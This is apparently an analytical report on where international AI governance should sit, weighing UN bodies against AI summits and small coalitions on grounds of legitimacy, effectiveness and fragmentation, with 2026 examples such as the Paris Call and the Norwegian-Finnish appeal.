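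### States are not peoples

A forum can include every government and still leave out most people's views. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states isn't enough to make an institution legitimate, because many governments abuse their own citizens, and a government that lacks legitimacy can't confer it on an institution. They also don't think a worldwide democracy could provide that legitimacy in the foreseeable future, because no global political community exists to support one.

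Giving each state an equal vote also gives people very unequal weight. *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024) describes a group of 108 countries with populations near or under 10 million. Together they have 56% of the votes in the General Assembly. Even if each had 10 million people, their combined population would be smaller than that of India, which has one vote.

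Governments and their citizens may have opposite interests over the use of AI for domestic surveillance, so an assembly of governments has little reason to bring it up. According to the Global Network Initiative, it was one of the subjects largely missing from the Global Dialogue. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 41 governments, welcomed the Dialogue but insisted that it must remain genuinely inclusive to succeed, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

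Limiting membership to democracies would solve part of this problem. But Buchanan and Keohane point out that democracies tend to be richer and more powerful than other countries, so a club of democracies might neglect the world's poorest people.

They also provide what may be the best defence of including every state, which is that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful ones acting inside an institution than outside it. On this view, a seat at the UN protects a small country from domination even if the seat represents its people badly. The argument works only if powerful countries accept the institution's limits.

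### A two-person mission at each forum

*How Many at the Table?*, a study of national delegations, points out that many international organisations give each country one vote but do not equalise the size of delegations. A hypothetical island state with two diplomats in Geneva would have an equal vote but be at a large disadvantage to countries with bigger delegations.

The island would almost certainly not have been among the 28 countries at the Bletchley Park summit. It could probably have gone to the one in New Delhi, but someone would have had to pay for the flights. The host would already have written most of the declaration by the time the island's delegates arrived. They could have suggested changes, but no rule required the host to respond. They could also have refused to endorse the text, but few people would have noticed, since about 90 others had endorsed it. The trip might still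 have been worthwhile, because a minister from a small country rarely gets so many chances to meet technology companies and possible donors in one week.

The island automatically has a place at the Global Dialogue. In 2026 the organisers ran at most two thematic discussions at once, partly to help small delegations. Two diplomats could just about have covered both, but that would have left nobody for the 59 side events or for informal talks. *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?*, which covers delegations from 1993 to 2016, describes the same difficulty at the Assembly, where meetings overlap and the agenda grew from 120 items in 1946 to 335 in 2016.

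The two diplomats would also have other work. *Climate change and the active participation of small states in international organisations* cites Fiji, whose handful of staff in Geneva dealt with every UN agency there, represented the country in neighbouring states and provided consular services. They also could not count on much outside help, since the UN lists only four contributors to its support for participants from developing countries: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry.

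Speaking time was too short for every delegation to say much. But Uruguay delivered a joint statement for the Group of 77 and China, the large bloc of developing countries (Group of 77, 2026). If the island belonged to the bloc, it could have tried to add a sentence to that statement. The sentence would have carried more weight there than in the island's own speech, but more than 130 other governments could have objected to it first.

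Coalitions can work, though. A representative of the Marshall Islands told Swissinfo that her country had succeeded with a resolution in Geneva because it worked "as a group" with other small island states. Lupel and colleagues also recommend that small countries become experts on one subject, act as mediators or chair negotiations. Larger countries may see them as less threatening in that role. The Dialogue's choice of co-chairs already follows this pattern. A small country can also run a summit. Switzerland, which has roughly nine million people, is about to do so, but few small countries have its money.

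The island would gain most in the steps that follow the Dialogue, because its equal status is much more useful when the UN takes a decision than when it only holds a discussion. The co-chairs could leave the island's views out of their summary. But governments have to agree on the common understandings planned for 2027, and if the Assembly votes on the Dialogue's future, the island's vote will count as much as China's.

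Even then, a formal right mainly helps countries with the staff to use it. The ITU is open to nearly every country, but Stokel-Walker found Chinese organisations leading much of its new work on AI, including an international effort to evaluate models and a group on AI in robots and other physical systems. One participant's explanation was that the Chinese had planned and organised themselves, while Western executives no longer knew what the ITU was. A two-person mission can easily miss such opportunities too, because its staff lack the time to pursue them.

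### Could a summit be legitimate without the UN?

Defenders of the summits can find support in the same political theory, because Buchanan and Keohane do not require every state's consent for an institution to be legitimate. They ask whether it avoids serious injustice, provides benefits that people could not get otherwise and lives up to its own stated aims. They also want outsiders to have enough information to check whether it does.

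A summit could do much of this without a UN resolution. The host could publish its criteria for invitations, release the draft declaration for comment and explain why it rejected suggestions. It could report on earlier promises, pay for delegates who cannot afford to come and, as Hickok and colleagues suggest, put governments, companies and civil society in the same working sessions.

Defenders of the summits could also borrow Scharpf's suggestion that, where EU members cannot all agree, smaller groups should be allowed to adopt common rules that apply only to themselves. A summit declaration already works roughly this way, since a government that dislikes it can stay out. It would also be unfair to condemn a summit on testing models for failing to build data centres in poor countries. Buchanan and Keohane call this mistake "duty dumping", which means assigning a duty to an institution simply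 because it has the means and nobody else is doing the job.

Supporters of the UN can fairly answer that staying out of an agreement does not always protect a country from its effects. If a few governments and companies decide which models are safe enough to sell, everyone else has to live with the result. Scharpf's smaller groups would also operate inside the EU, under treaties that every member has ratified, whereas the summits are not part of any larger body. Even if one host runs a summit well, it cannot require the next host to do the same. Buchanan and Keohane want an institution to be open to challenge over who may hold it to account, but the summits have no office where an excluded country could complain and no charter it could try to amend.

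The UN does not pass all these tests either. Its Scientific Panel publishes no declarations of interest, and its Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, which became notorious for corruption, is one of Buchanan and Keohane's main examples of an institution violating its own procedures. Results matter as well as rules. Third World Network reports that two networks of civil society groups from developing countries asked the Dialogue to redress injustices in how AI is developing, so representation alone is unlikely to satisfy them.

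Universal membership gives the UN the better claim to make rules that every country would have to follow, but that does not mean all AI governance should move there. The members of the network of testing institutes, for example, can agree on how to run a good evaluation without consulting the rest of the world. They would need much wider consent to tell other countries which models to allow.

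## Effectiveness: the argument for a small or specialised forum

If the ten members of the testing network can agree on good evaluations without consulting everyone else, perhaps a small forum could also agree on how companies should build and release their most capable models. This is the main argument for keeping the summits separate from the UN. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A few companies in a few countries build frontier AI.
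2. A few governments can agree more easily than many.
3. The companies have to be in the room, because they control the models.
4. The attention of presidents and prime ministers produces promises that officials cannot obtain.
5. Universal bodies settle on the lowest common denominator, which is the most their least willing member will accept.
6. Frontier AI therefore needs a forum of its own.

Both sides accept that few companies build frontier AI. In November 2026, António Guterres said that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But he concluded that the UN should lead, because it is the only place where the whole world is represented.

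The industry is concentrated, so it is clear who has to change their behaviour, but that doesn't settle who should decide what they must do or where the damage would occur. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, points out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A small forum could settle how companies test a model, but it could not prepare the countries outside it for an attack that uses that model.

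### Why small groups agree more easily

Climate diplomacy offers one of the clearest arguments for small groups. In *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, the political scientist David Victor (2006) set out to explain why years of UN climate talks had achieved so little. He started from what the scholar Arild Underdal called the "law of the least ambitious program", which holds that when every government has to consent, an agreement can go no further than the least ambitious government will allow. Victor proposed reducing the number of countries and choosing them carefully, so that the most important ones take part and have strong reasons not to break the deal.

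Suppose, for example, that five governments are negotiating how strictly companies must test their models, on a scale from 0 to 10. The strictest levels they would accept are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 2. If all five must agree, the result is 2. Without the most reluctant government, it is 6. Adding a sixth government that must also agree can lower the result but cannot raise it.

But if the reluctant government is home to half the companies, the stricter agreement covers only half the models. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a similar problem because it set emission limits only for richer countries. Victor (2016), in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us*, points out that most of the growth in emissions came from the countries it left out. A small group therefore has to include the countries that matter most, even if they are less willing than others. For frontier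 AI, that means at least the United States and probably China.

A small group could cover more of the AI problem than of climate change, because a few dozen companies at most build frontier models, while emissions come from almost every part of every economy. But a company or country that ignores an agreement on AI might gain a lead within months, which makes cheating more tempting than it is under a climate agreement.

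In his 2006 article, Victor also urged governments to make more use of non-binding agreements, high-level conferences and reviews of what each country had done, which is advice that suits the summits well. Ten years later he explained why, using research on pollution in Europe. Binding promises made governments wary of offering anything they weren't sure they could deliver, while non-binding ones let them aim higher. In the North Sea talks, regular high-level conferences and reviews turned ambitious goals into plans that governments followed, and governments that fell short had to explain themselves.

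The AI summits have non-binding promises and high-level conferences, but no reviews of whether members keep their promises. Victor's work therefore supports a small summit series with such reviews more than it supports the series as hosts have run it so far.

### What leaders and companies add

The strongest evidence for including companies is still the promises they made in Seoul. Companies also know things about their models that governments do not. But if companies have to sign a text, they also have to accept its wording, so Underdal's law applies to them as well as to governments, and each developer invited is another party that can ask for something milder.

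The Seoul summit also offers a little evidence that leaders' promises are more likely to be carried out than ministers' promises. The leaders' plan for a network of testing institutes succeeded, while the ministers' promise on risk thresholds apparently came to nothing. However, connecting institutes, some of which already existed, was much easier than defining an intolerable risk, so the difference may have had little to do with who signed.

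Leaders also gave AI less attention when the summits began. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. A few lines in a speech are worth much less than a day of negotiating with companies, but it is no longer plausible that leaders would forget about AI without a dedicated summit.

### Do universal bodies settle for the minimum?

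The UN's record on climate change shows how agreements can be reduced to the lowest common denominator. Victor argues that governments could agree on the UN's 1992 climate convention only by watering it down. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, they sought a stronger agreement but ended in gridlock. The points of agreement from the first Global Dialogue on AI were similarly bland.

However, a universal agreement can be demanding if it deals with one well-defined problem. Every UN member state has joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the treaty has largely phased those chemicals out. Velasco and colleagues attribute its success partly to its clearly defined scope.

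Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, each government set its own pledge instead of bargaining over a common target for emission cuts, so a reluctant country could offer little without holding back the others. Governments also agreed to make new pledges every five years and to review their collective progress regularly. Victor credits the agreement to this flexibility, to skilful French diplomacy, and to smaller groups of countries that had already been working outside the UN on forests, the Arctic and pollutants such as methane. Supporters of both kinds of forum can reasonably cite the Paris Agreement as evidence.

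The Paris Agreement also shows that universal bodies can aim too high. It includes the goal of limiting warming to well below 2°C, and ideally to 1.5°C, which Victor thought was already out of reach. He argued that governments could endorse the goal because no single country was responsible for achieving it. The Seoul ministers' promise on thresholds had the same weakness, although far fewer governments made it.

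Seeking everyone's consent on a broad range of subjects leads to weak agreements, at large summits as well as at the UN. The principles in the New Delhi declaration, for example, are mild. The General Assembly can at least outvote objectors, as it did when it appointed the Scientific Panel, but it cannot make them cooperate.

The premise is therefore a fair description of broad texts that need everyone's agreement, but not of narrow treaties, pledges that countries set for themselves, or decisions by majority vote.

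### The case for a distinct focus

Velasco argues for a separate forum more because of its subject than its size. Before the Paris summit, she argued that the series needed a clear niche, because no other major forum dealt mainly with the most capable AI systems. She recommended that the summits keep that focus, give companies and civil society a real role, and plan their agenda closely with the AI safety institutes. The institutes would supply expertise, and the summits would help them agree on shared research and common ways of testing.

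Velasco expected that a broader agenda would leave some subjects with shallow treatment or none, because the most senior people can't engage deeply with five workstreams at once. It would also make it harder for hosts with less money to build on what earlier hosts did. Promises on unrelated subjects would pile up until they became difficult to track.

Velasco and colleagues add in their Oxford memo that a broader agenda brings in many more technology companies, along with their existing disputes with governments, for instance over social media. But they also think a narrow focus on safety can look too negative and push the benefits of AI aside. They accept that the summit series should discuss benefits as well, provided that frontier AI remains the main topic.

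### A defence of a summit that no longer exists

This argument no longer fits the summits, which have grown from a small meeting on the risks of frontier AI into the kind of huge public event Velasco warned against. During the New Delhi summit, Chatham House called it "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. Safety and security, which had once defined the agenda, now competed with promises to develop and spread AI faster.

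This objection is serious because it holds even if small groups agree more easily and frontier AI needs its own forum. The New Delhi summit was not small, and frontier AI was only part of its programme. The last two hosts abandoned the format used at Bletchley Park and Seoul, so pointing to those two summits does not defend the current ones.

Chatham House would rather focus on smaller expert or regional meetings, which would develop and test solutions that larger gatherings could then adopt. It calls this approach "splintering to scale". Its examples include work on technical standards for safety, efforts by civil society groups to agree on red lines, and a conference on safe and ethical AI that scientists from many countries, including China, were due to attend. It argues that scientists can build trust across political divides, and that countries such as Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland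 could champion the results.

International trade rules grew in a similar way. According to Victor, governments began in the 1940s with simple agreements that suited their own interests, then took on harder subjects as they gained confidence. This led to the World Trade Organization in 1995, about half a century later. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because Chatham House itself worries that a global AI crisis could come before effective governance is in place.

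Participants in expert meetings also usually cannot commit a government or a company to anything. Chatham House recognises that someone with authority has to adopt their proposals later. Its approach therefore still needs large gatherings, though the Global Dialogue could serve this purpose as well as a summit. Chatham House also warns that small meetings can reproduce the inequalities of power that cause trouble in large ones.

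Defenders of the summits have two replies. The first accepts the criticism and proposes refocusing the series on frontier AI, as Velasco suggested, perhaps with a separate track for everything else. But the host would still choose the agenda, and Switzerland's theme for 2027 leaves room for almost any subject. Many of the countries that joined in New Delhi also care more about computing power and skills than about dangerous capabilities, and they would have good reason to resent a narrower agenda.

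The other reply is that an imperfect summit is better than none. Chatham House also accepts this, saying that each gathering so far has made progress. Summits also bring people to one city, where they can hold their own smaller meetings, as the organisers of the sessions on company safety frameworks did in Paris. The reply is convincing if a summit costs little and doesn't get in the way of anything better. It would be much weaker if leaders who had spent two days in New Delhi felt they had done their part for the year.

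### Two calls in the autumn of 2026

In autumn 2026, leaders twice tried to deal with frontier AI without waiting for the next summit, which provided a rough test of this argument.

In early September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of AI development. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre responded that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. By 16 September he was in close contact with other leaders. On 21 September, he and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched a joint appeal, which appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

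Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries had signed by then, along with the president of the European Commission. Most of the countries were European, but Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit, had also signed. The United States and China had not. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would do work that no international body does today, but someone would first have to define the thresholds, and the Seoul promise failed at that step.

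Macron's meeting followed on 9 November, at the Élysée Palace and by video. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), around 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build ways of shutting their models down, "including during training and internal use". The Council of Europe's convention largely leaves out those stages.

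| | Norwegian and Finnish call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| First signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | 9 governments and 9 companies, on the Dutch list |
| Signatories by 20 November | 32 states and the European Commission | 17 states and 10 developers |
| Type of text | Requests to companies, governments and UN members | Promises by the signatories |
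| Independent evaluation | Required, with enough access for evaluators | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | None, though signatories may explore a mechanism for incidents |
| Deadline | None | None |

Counts of the first Paris signatories differ slightly. Stanciuc listed six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list. By 23 November, Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica.

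Speed is the clearest success. Støre and Stubb issued their calls about two weeks after the warnings that prompted them. The General Assembly took eleven months to turn the Global Digital Compact into a resolution creating the Panel and the Dialogue, and the next AI summit was nine months away. The comparison is slightly unfair to the General Assembly, since writing an appeal is much easier than designing an institution. Still, an annual event can't respond to a sudden alarm unless its members also meet between summits.

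The texts have achieved much less in practice. By early December they had led to no new institution, common standard or agreed risk limit. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. That condition would give a small group of countries leverage over developers that had not signed, but the Call does not include it.

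The two calls also offer mixed evidence on including companies. Governments acting without companies asked for mandatory testing. When companies signed as well, the developers' promise to support independent evaluators came with several qualifications, roughly as Underdal's law would predict. However, the signatories also committed themselves to strict safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, and the companies made promises in their own names, which outsiders can check.

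### Did they need the summits or the UN?

Neither call needed an AI summit as a venue. Støre was already preparing to discuss AI at the General Assembly, so he had an occasion there, and the request for a new institution was addressed to UN members. Macron held his meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference, and could gather leaders and executives without the summit series or the UN.

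Both texts still relied on earlier work. The Paris Call cited the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima process and Évian meeting, a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, and the Norwegian and Finnish call. Its signatories also expected the international network of testing institutes to help make evaluations comparable. That network grew out of the Seoul summit, so the summit series made the Paris Call easier to write despite having no part in organising it.

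The list of companies is better evidence for the summits. Google, Meta and a Chinese developer signed the Seoul commitments. At the Paris meeting, the US Treasury Secretary took part but did not sign, and neither Google nor Meta had joined by the next day. None of the ten companies Stanciuc named is Chinese. Britain and South Korea had six months to prepare in 2024, when the politics were also easier, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But a quickly arranged meeting does not guarantee that the most important companies will sign.

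Some follow-up has happened in small groups, much as Chatham House recommended. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to cooperate on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic and Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

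The UN also moved quickly, holding a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown with the government of Barbados on 23 November. The organisers expected only about 150 participants, including company leaders, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the Scientific Panel, and did not plan to negotiate an outcome. Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and urged member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill described the proposal as something countries could use to build their own safety arrangements, not a treaty or regulation.

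The Bridgetown meeting showed that a small meeting on safety, with companies present, can take place under the UN's name. Even if frontier AI needs a specialised forum, that forum may not have to be outside the UN. But the meeting depended heavily on Guterres, and his successor may not want to hold another. The UN's small meetings can therefore depend as much on one person's enthusiasm as the summits do on their hosts.

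A regular series of summits can add a deadline for reporting back, like the one companies accepted in Seoul for their safety frameworks. The signatories of the Paris Call set no date for any of their promises. The Global Dialogue in May 2027 or the Geneva summit in June could provide one, but the text does not commit the signatories to report to either.

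## Fragmentation: the argument for bringing AI governance into one place

The Paris Call provides no place to report back, which is part of a wider problem. There are so many forums that governments and companies often don't know where to take a promise, an incident report or a complaint. People who want to consolidate AI governance call this fragmentation, and they expect one institution, or at least one coordinating process, to reduce it.

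### When variety becomes a problem

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define fragmentation as a patchwork of international institutions that deal with the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. In a centralised system, one umbrella body has authority over the issue. Most real arrangements fall in between. Trade is fairly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

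AI governance is clearly fragmented by this definition, but that doesn't prove anything is wrong with it. The Council of Europe wrote a treaty on human rights and the ITU writes technical standards, and there would be little point in making the same people do both. Cihon and colleagues describe several ways in which a patchwork can do real harm:

- Organisations pay for the same work more than once. Each secretariat needs its own machine learning experts, for example, and these are in high demand.
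- Rules conflict. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to correct this.
- States and companies pick the forum that suits them, a practice called forum shopping. Rich countries kept intellectual property away from the UN's trade and development body by pushing it towards another UN agency and then the WTO, despite protests from developing countries.
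- Small delegations and civil society groups can't afford to attend everything, so the best-staffed participants gain influence.

AI forums have not yet produced a conflict as bad as the one over hydrofluorocarbons, mainly because their texts require so little. A government can endorse the OECD's principles, UNESCO's recommendation and the New Delhi declaration without having to break any of them. Conflicts will become more likely as more rules become binding. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion whose participants were already worried that different methods of reporting incidents would make the reports hard to compare. The participants also noted that states including California and New York had coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, which did not require merging their regulators.

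### Seven meetings in six weeks

The summer of 2026 shows how crowded the calendar has become. Tanner and colleagues list these events between mid-June and late July:

| Dates | Event | Place | Main business on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | G7 summit | Évian | Child safety, supply chains, incident sharing |
| 25–26 June | Pax Silica summit, led by the United States | Washington | Supply chains for chips and minerals |
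| 6–7 July | Global Dialogue | Geneva | Opportunities, unequal access, safety, human rights |
| 6–10 July | WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on the information society | Geneva | Digital development |
| 7–10 July | AI for Good | Geneva | Testing, security of AI agents, deepfakes, energy |
| 17–20 July | World AI Conference and a high-level governance meeting | Shanghai | Industry exhibition, policy, cooperation |
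| 23–25 July | APEC meetings for Asia-Pacific economies | China | Digital and AI policy, skills, data |

At least one of the seven events was running on 17 of the 41 days from 15 June to 25 July. Three overlapped in Geneva on 7 July. The World AI Conference alone planned more than 140 forums. Tanner and colleagues wrote their guide for a 23 July discussion about these meetings.

Some of these events addressed the same issues. G7 leaders called for AI systems suited to children's ages, and less than three weeks later Guterres proposed his child safety pledge in Geneva. The Scientific Panel is planning a brief on the same subject. At AI for Good, a Chinese government-linked academy launched an initiative to pool resources for evaluating models, although the network of testing institutes already works on common methods. This second overlap could be more burdensome, because developers might end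 up running similar tests in slightly different ways for different audiences.

The calendar is weaker evidence of duplication than it looks, though, because a leaders' summit, a trade fair and a meeting about mineral supplies serve different purposes. Most governments also weren't invited to the G7, Pax Silica or APEC events, so they had fewer to attend. Holding three events in Geneva in the same week saved delegates some flights, which is why Chatham House favours linking forums this way.

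None of the seven events belonged to the AI summit series, so abolishing the series after New Delhi would have left the summer of 2026 just as crowded. Ending the summits would usefully remove one large event a year, but AI governance would still be far from consolidated.

### What a single body would gain and lose

Cihon and colleagues wrote before the first AI summit and drew mostly on trade, environmental and labour institutions. They didn't assess a particular design for an AI body, so their work is most useful as a list of things to check.

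The clearest gain from centralization is political power. The WTO became so influential that people drafting environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. By contrast, the UN's Internet Governance Forum can discuss almost any internet issue but has no mandate to negotiate agreements. Merging AI forums would bring power like the WTO's only if governments also gave the new body some authority. A single Global Dialogue that still ended in a co-chairs' summary would be easier to find but would have little more power.

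A central body should also be more efficient. Governments would pay for one secretariat, report once and send people to fewer places. Poorer countries and civil society groups would probably gain most, since travel and staff take up a larger share of their budgets.

However, central institutions are slow to create. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol and another eight to bring it into force. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26%, while the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The later talks also covered many more subjects, so the number of parties doesn't fully explain why they took longer. But Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations to be especially hard when a few states have much more at stake than others and companies know more than governments, and both are true of AI.

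A central institution can be brittle, breaking or losing its usefulness when circumstances change. It also gives lobbyists one obvious target. Cihon and colleagues mention undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Companies can gain undue influence in a patchwork too, since a powerful company can send people to every forum and a small charity can't. The worst outcome they describe, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation", is a central body that achieves little but survives and blocks better efforts.

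Governments can reduce that danger by setting expiry dates and renegotiating regularly. The coming review of the Panel and the Dialogue is one such safeguard, though it also makes planning harder for both bodies.

A central body also has to choose between having many members and asking a lot of them. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light partly so that the US president could join without a vote in the Senate. The United States joined, but the weaker obligations applied to every other country too. With separate agreements, a reluctant power can sign only the ones it likes, which may be better than signing none.

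Forum shopping can help or harm. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN process and won a ban through a new treaty, but a company can use the same freedom to sign the mildest text available. Google and Meta did not have to explain why they did not join the Paris Call at its launch, though they may have had reasons other than wanting a milder text.

Cihon and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the institutions in a fragmented system contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps. In 2026, AI governance does fairly well at avoiding contradictions. It shows some cooperation, such as the OECD running the G7's reporting framework. It does badly at filling gaps, such as the lack of international inspection before release. These gaps are a good argument for building a new institution, but merging existing forums would not by itself create international inspection.

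### Can a loose set of institutions do better?

The best-known defence of fragmented governance comes from climate policy. In the early 2000s, scholars noticed that several institutions were making rules about genetic resources with none of them in charge, as Orsini recounts in *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance*. They called such an arrangement a "regime complex". Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, describe it as a loosely coupled set of institutions. They overlap and influence one another, but no overall plan or hierarchy holds them together. (Keohane also wrote on legitimacy with Buchanan, and Victor is the scholar who argued for small groups in climate talks.)

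In their account, governments build one comprehensive institution when the most powerful countries want roughly the same thing. When interests differ, countries create narrower arrangements to suit themselves and then resist changing them. By 2010, climate policy included UN treaties, a G20 agreement on fossil fuel subsidies, World Bank funds and many deals between pairs of countries.

Keohane and Victor see two advantages in having several institutions rather than one. Different groups can make rules suited to different problems, and they can change those rules at different speeds. A single institution is a monopoly, so its mistakes are hard to escape. The Kyoto Protocol let rich countries earn credits by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones, but studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds of the credits did not represent real cuts. Reforming the system still proved very difficult. Kazakhstan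 tried for more than a decade to join the countries that could trade emissions under the protocol, but the procedures kept it out.

Keohane and Victor compare a regime complex with the comprehensive institutions that governments would realistically accept, and they agree that an ideal comprehensive one would be better. This is a narrower claim than some defenders of loose governance suggest. In a lecture, Keohane (2010) described the approach as making "the best of a bad situation". In the published version of their article, Keohane and Victor (2011) also saw little reason to expect emission cuts fast enough to keep warming to two degrees, so a regime complex can be better than the available alternative and still not solve the problem.

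They judge a regime complex by six standards: whether its parts fit together, whether it answers to the people affected, whether it works, whether its rules are clear, whether it is stable, and whether it keeps up with the science. The AI forums would probably score best on keeping up with the science, since they can draw on two international scientific reports. They would do badly on clear rules and on answering to the people affected, because their declarations are vague and have little formal follow-up.

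The comparison with climate change also has limits. Experiments are most useful when people have time to learn from failures. AI changes quickly, which favours institutions that can adapt, but a serious accident might leave governments no time to compare approaches. It would help to know in advance which institution is in charge, particularly in an emergency.

### The case against a single AI agency

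Guterres and Gill spoke in favour of a global AI agency around the time Guterres convened his Advisory Body. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil objected that no single organisation could deal well with problems as different as autonomous weapons, facial recognition and poor countries' access to technology. Each already belongs to a separate field with its own experts and laws.

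This argument is strong against an agency that covers all of AI, but much weaker against one with a limited task. Cihon and colleagues point out that a central body could cover only the riskiest uses of AI, or only the computing hardware behind it. They add that countries run environment ministries even though nobody can say exactly what counts as the environment.

Nabil also rejects the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear power depends on rare physical materials and often secret knowledge, whereas data, algorithms and AI expertise are much easier to obtain, and private companies do most AI development. That is true of AI in general, but less so of frontier AI. Nabil accepts that only a handful of countries and companies have advanced capabilities. Those capabilities also require large data centres, which inspectors could at least find.

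A more serious difficulty is that governments disagree about the danger. In October 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, a non-binding text about the need to understand the problem. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight, including China, Israel and Turkey, abstained. An agency with inspection powers would require much more of governments than that resolution did.

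Nabil would rather have existing UN agencies develop AI programmes in their own fields, with voluntary frameworks and advice for developing countries. This would use expertise the UN already has, but it would also spread the work across more offices, and somebody would still have to coordinate them.

Kerry and colleagues in the Forum for Cooperation on AI, run by Brookings and a Brussels think tank, similarly argue that no existing initiative can manage AI alone, and that governments should let several operate in parallel under a shared vision. They don't think a single governing body should be the goal in the foreseeable future.

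After a draft of the Advisory Body's final report leaked, Kerry put the case more sharply in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint* (Kerry, 2024). He argued that smaller groups had moved faster than 193 countries could, and that a network keeps working when one part fails. His example was the Hiroshima code of conduct, which drew on a Japanese project in the G7, talks between the United States and the EU, and promises companies had made to the White House. A group of 53 countries later endorsed the code. Brookings discloses general funding from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, companies that a strong agency would probably regulate, but says donors don't influence its findings.

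The Advisory Body's draft had called the existing patchwork "nascent and full of gaps" and said that it could not be truly global or comprehensive. Kerry replied that the draft never showed why governance had to be comprehensive, or which work on risks nobody was already doing. That reply looks weaker now, because the summits, the G7 and the OECD have had two more years and governments still have no shared way to inspect a frontier model or manage an emergency. Consolidationists can also answer the argument that a network keeps working when one member fails. That is true only if another member can do the same job, and no member can yet do either of these.

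The two sides are closer than their language suggests. According to Kerry, the draft did not recommend an international agency, and he accepted that a UN office for AI could be useful if it helped others to cooperate and left policy to them. In the July 2026 discussion, one speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was as "conductor of an orchestra". The main disagreement is over whether the UN, in that role, could tell other organisations to stop what they are doing. Kerry objected, for instance, to a proposed UN exchange that would evaluate the technical standards other organisations write.

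### Two scientific reports with the same chair

The scientific assessments are a good test of these arguments because two international groups now do similar work. Governments at Bletchley Park asked for a report on the safety of advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio became its chair. The UK government (2024) published an interim version on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, according to Mila (2025), the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

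The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), appeared two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Five months later the UN's Scientific Panel, with Bengio as co-chair, published its own report.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Scientific Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at Bletchley Park, 2023 | General Assembly, 2025 |
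| Published | 3 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Authors | More than 30 writers, led by Bengio | 40 members, co-chaired by Bengio and Maria Ressa |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser | The Assembly appointed the members |
| Support | Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila | UN staff; Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
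| Scope | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Length | 220 pages | 58 pages |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

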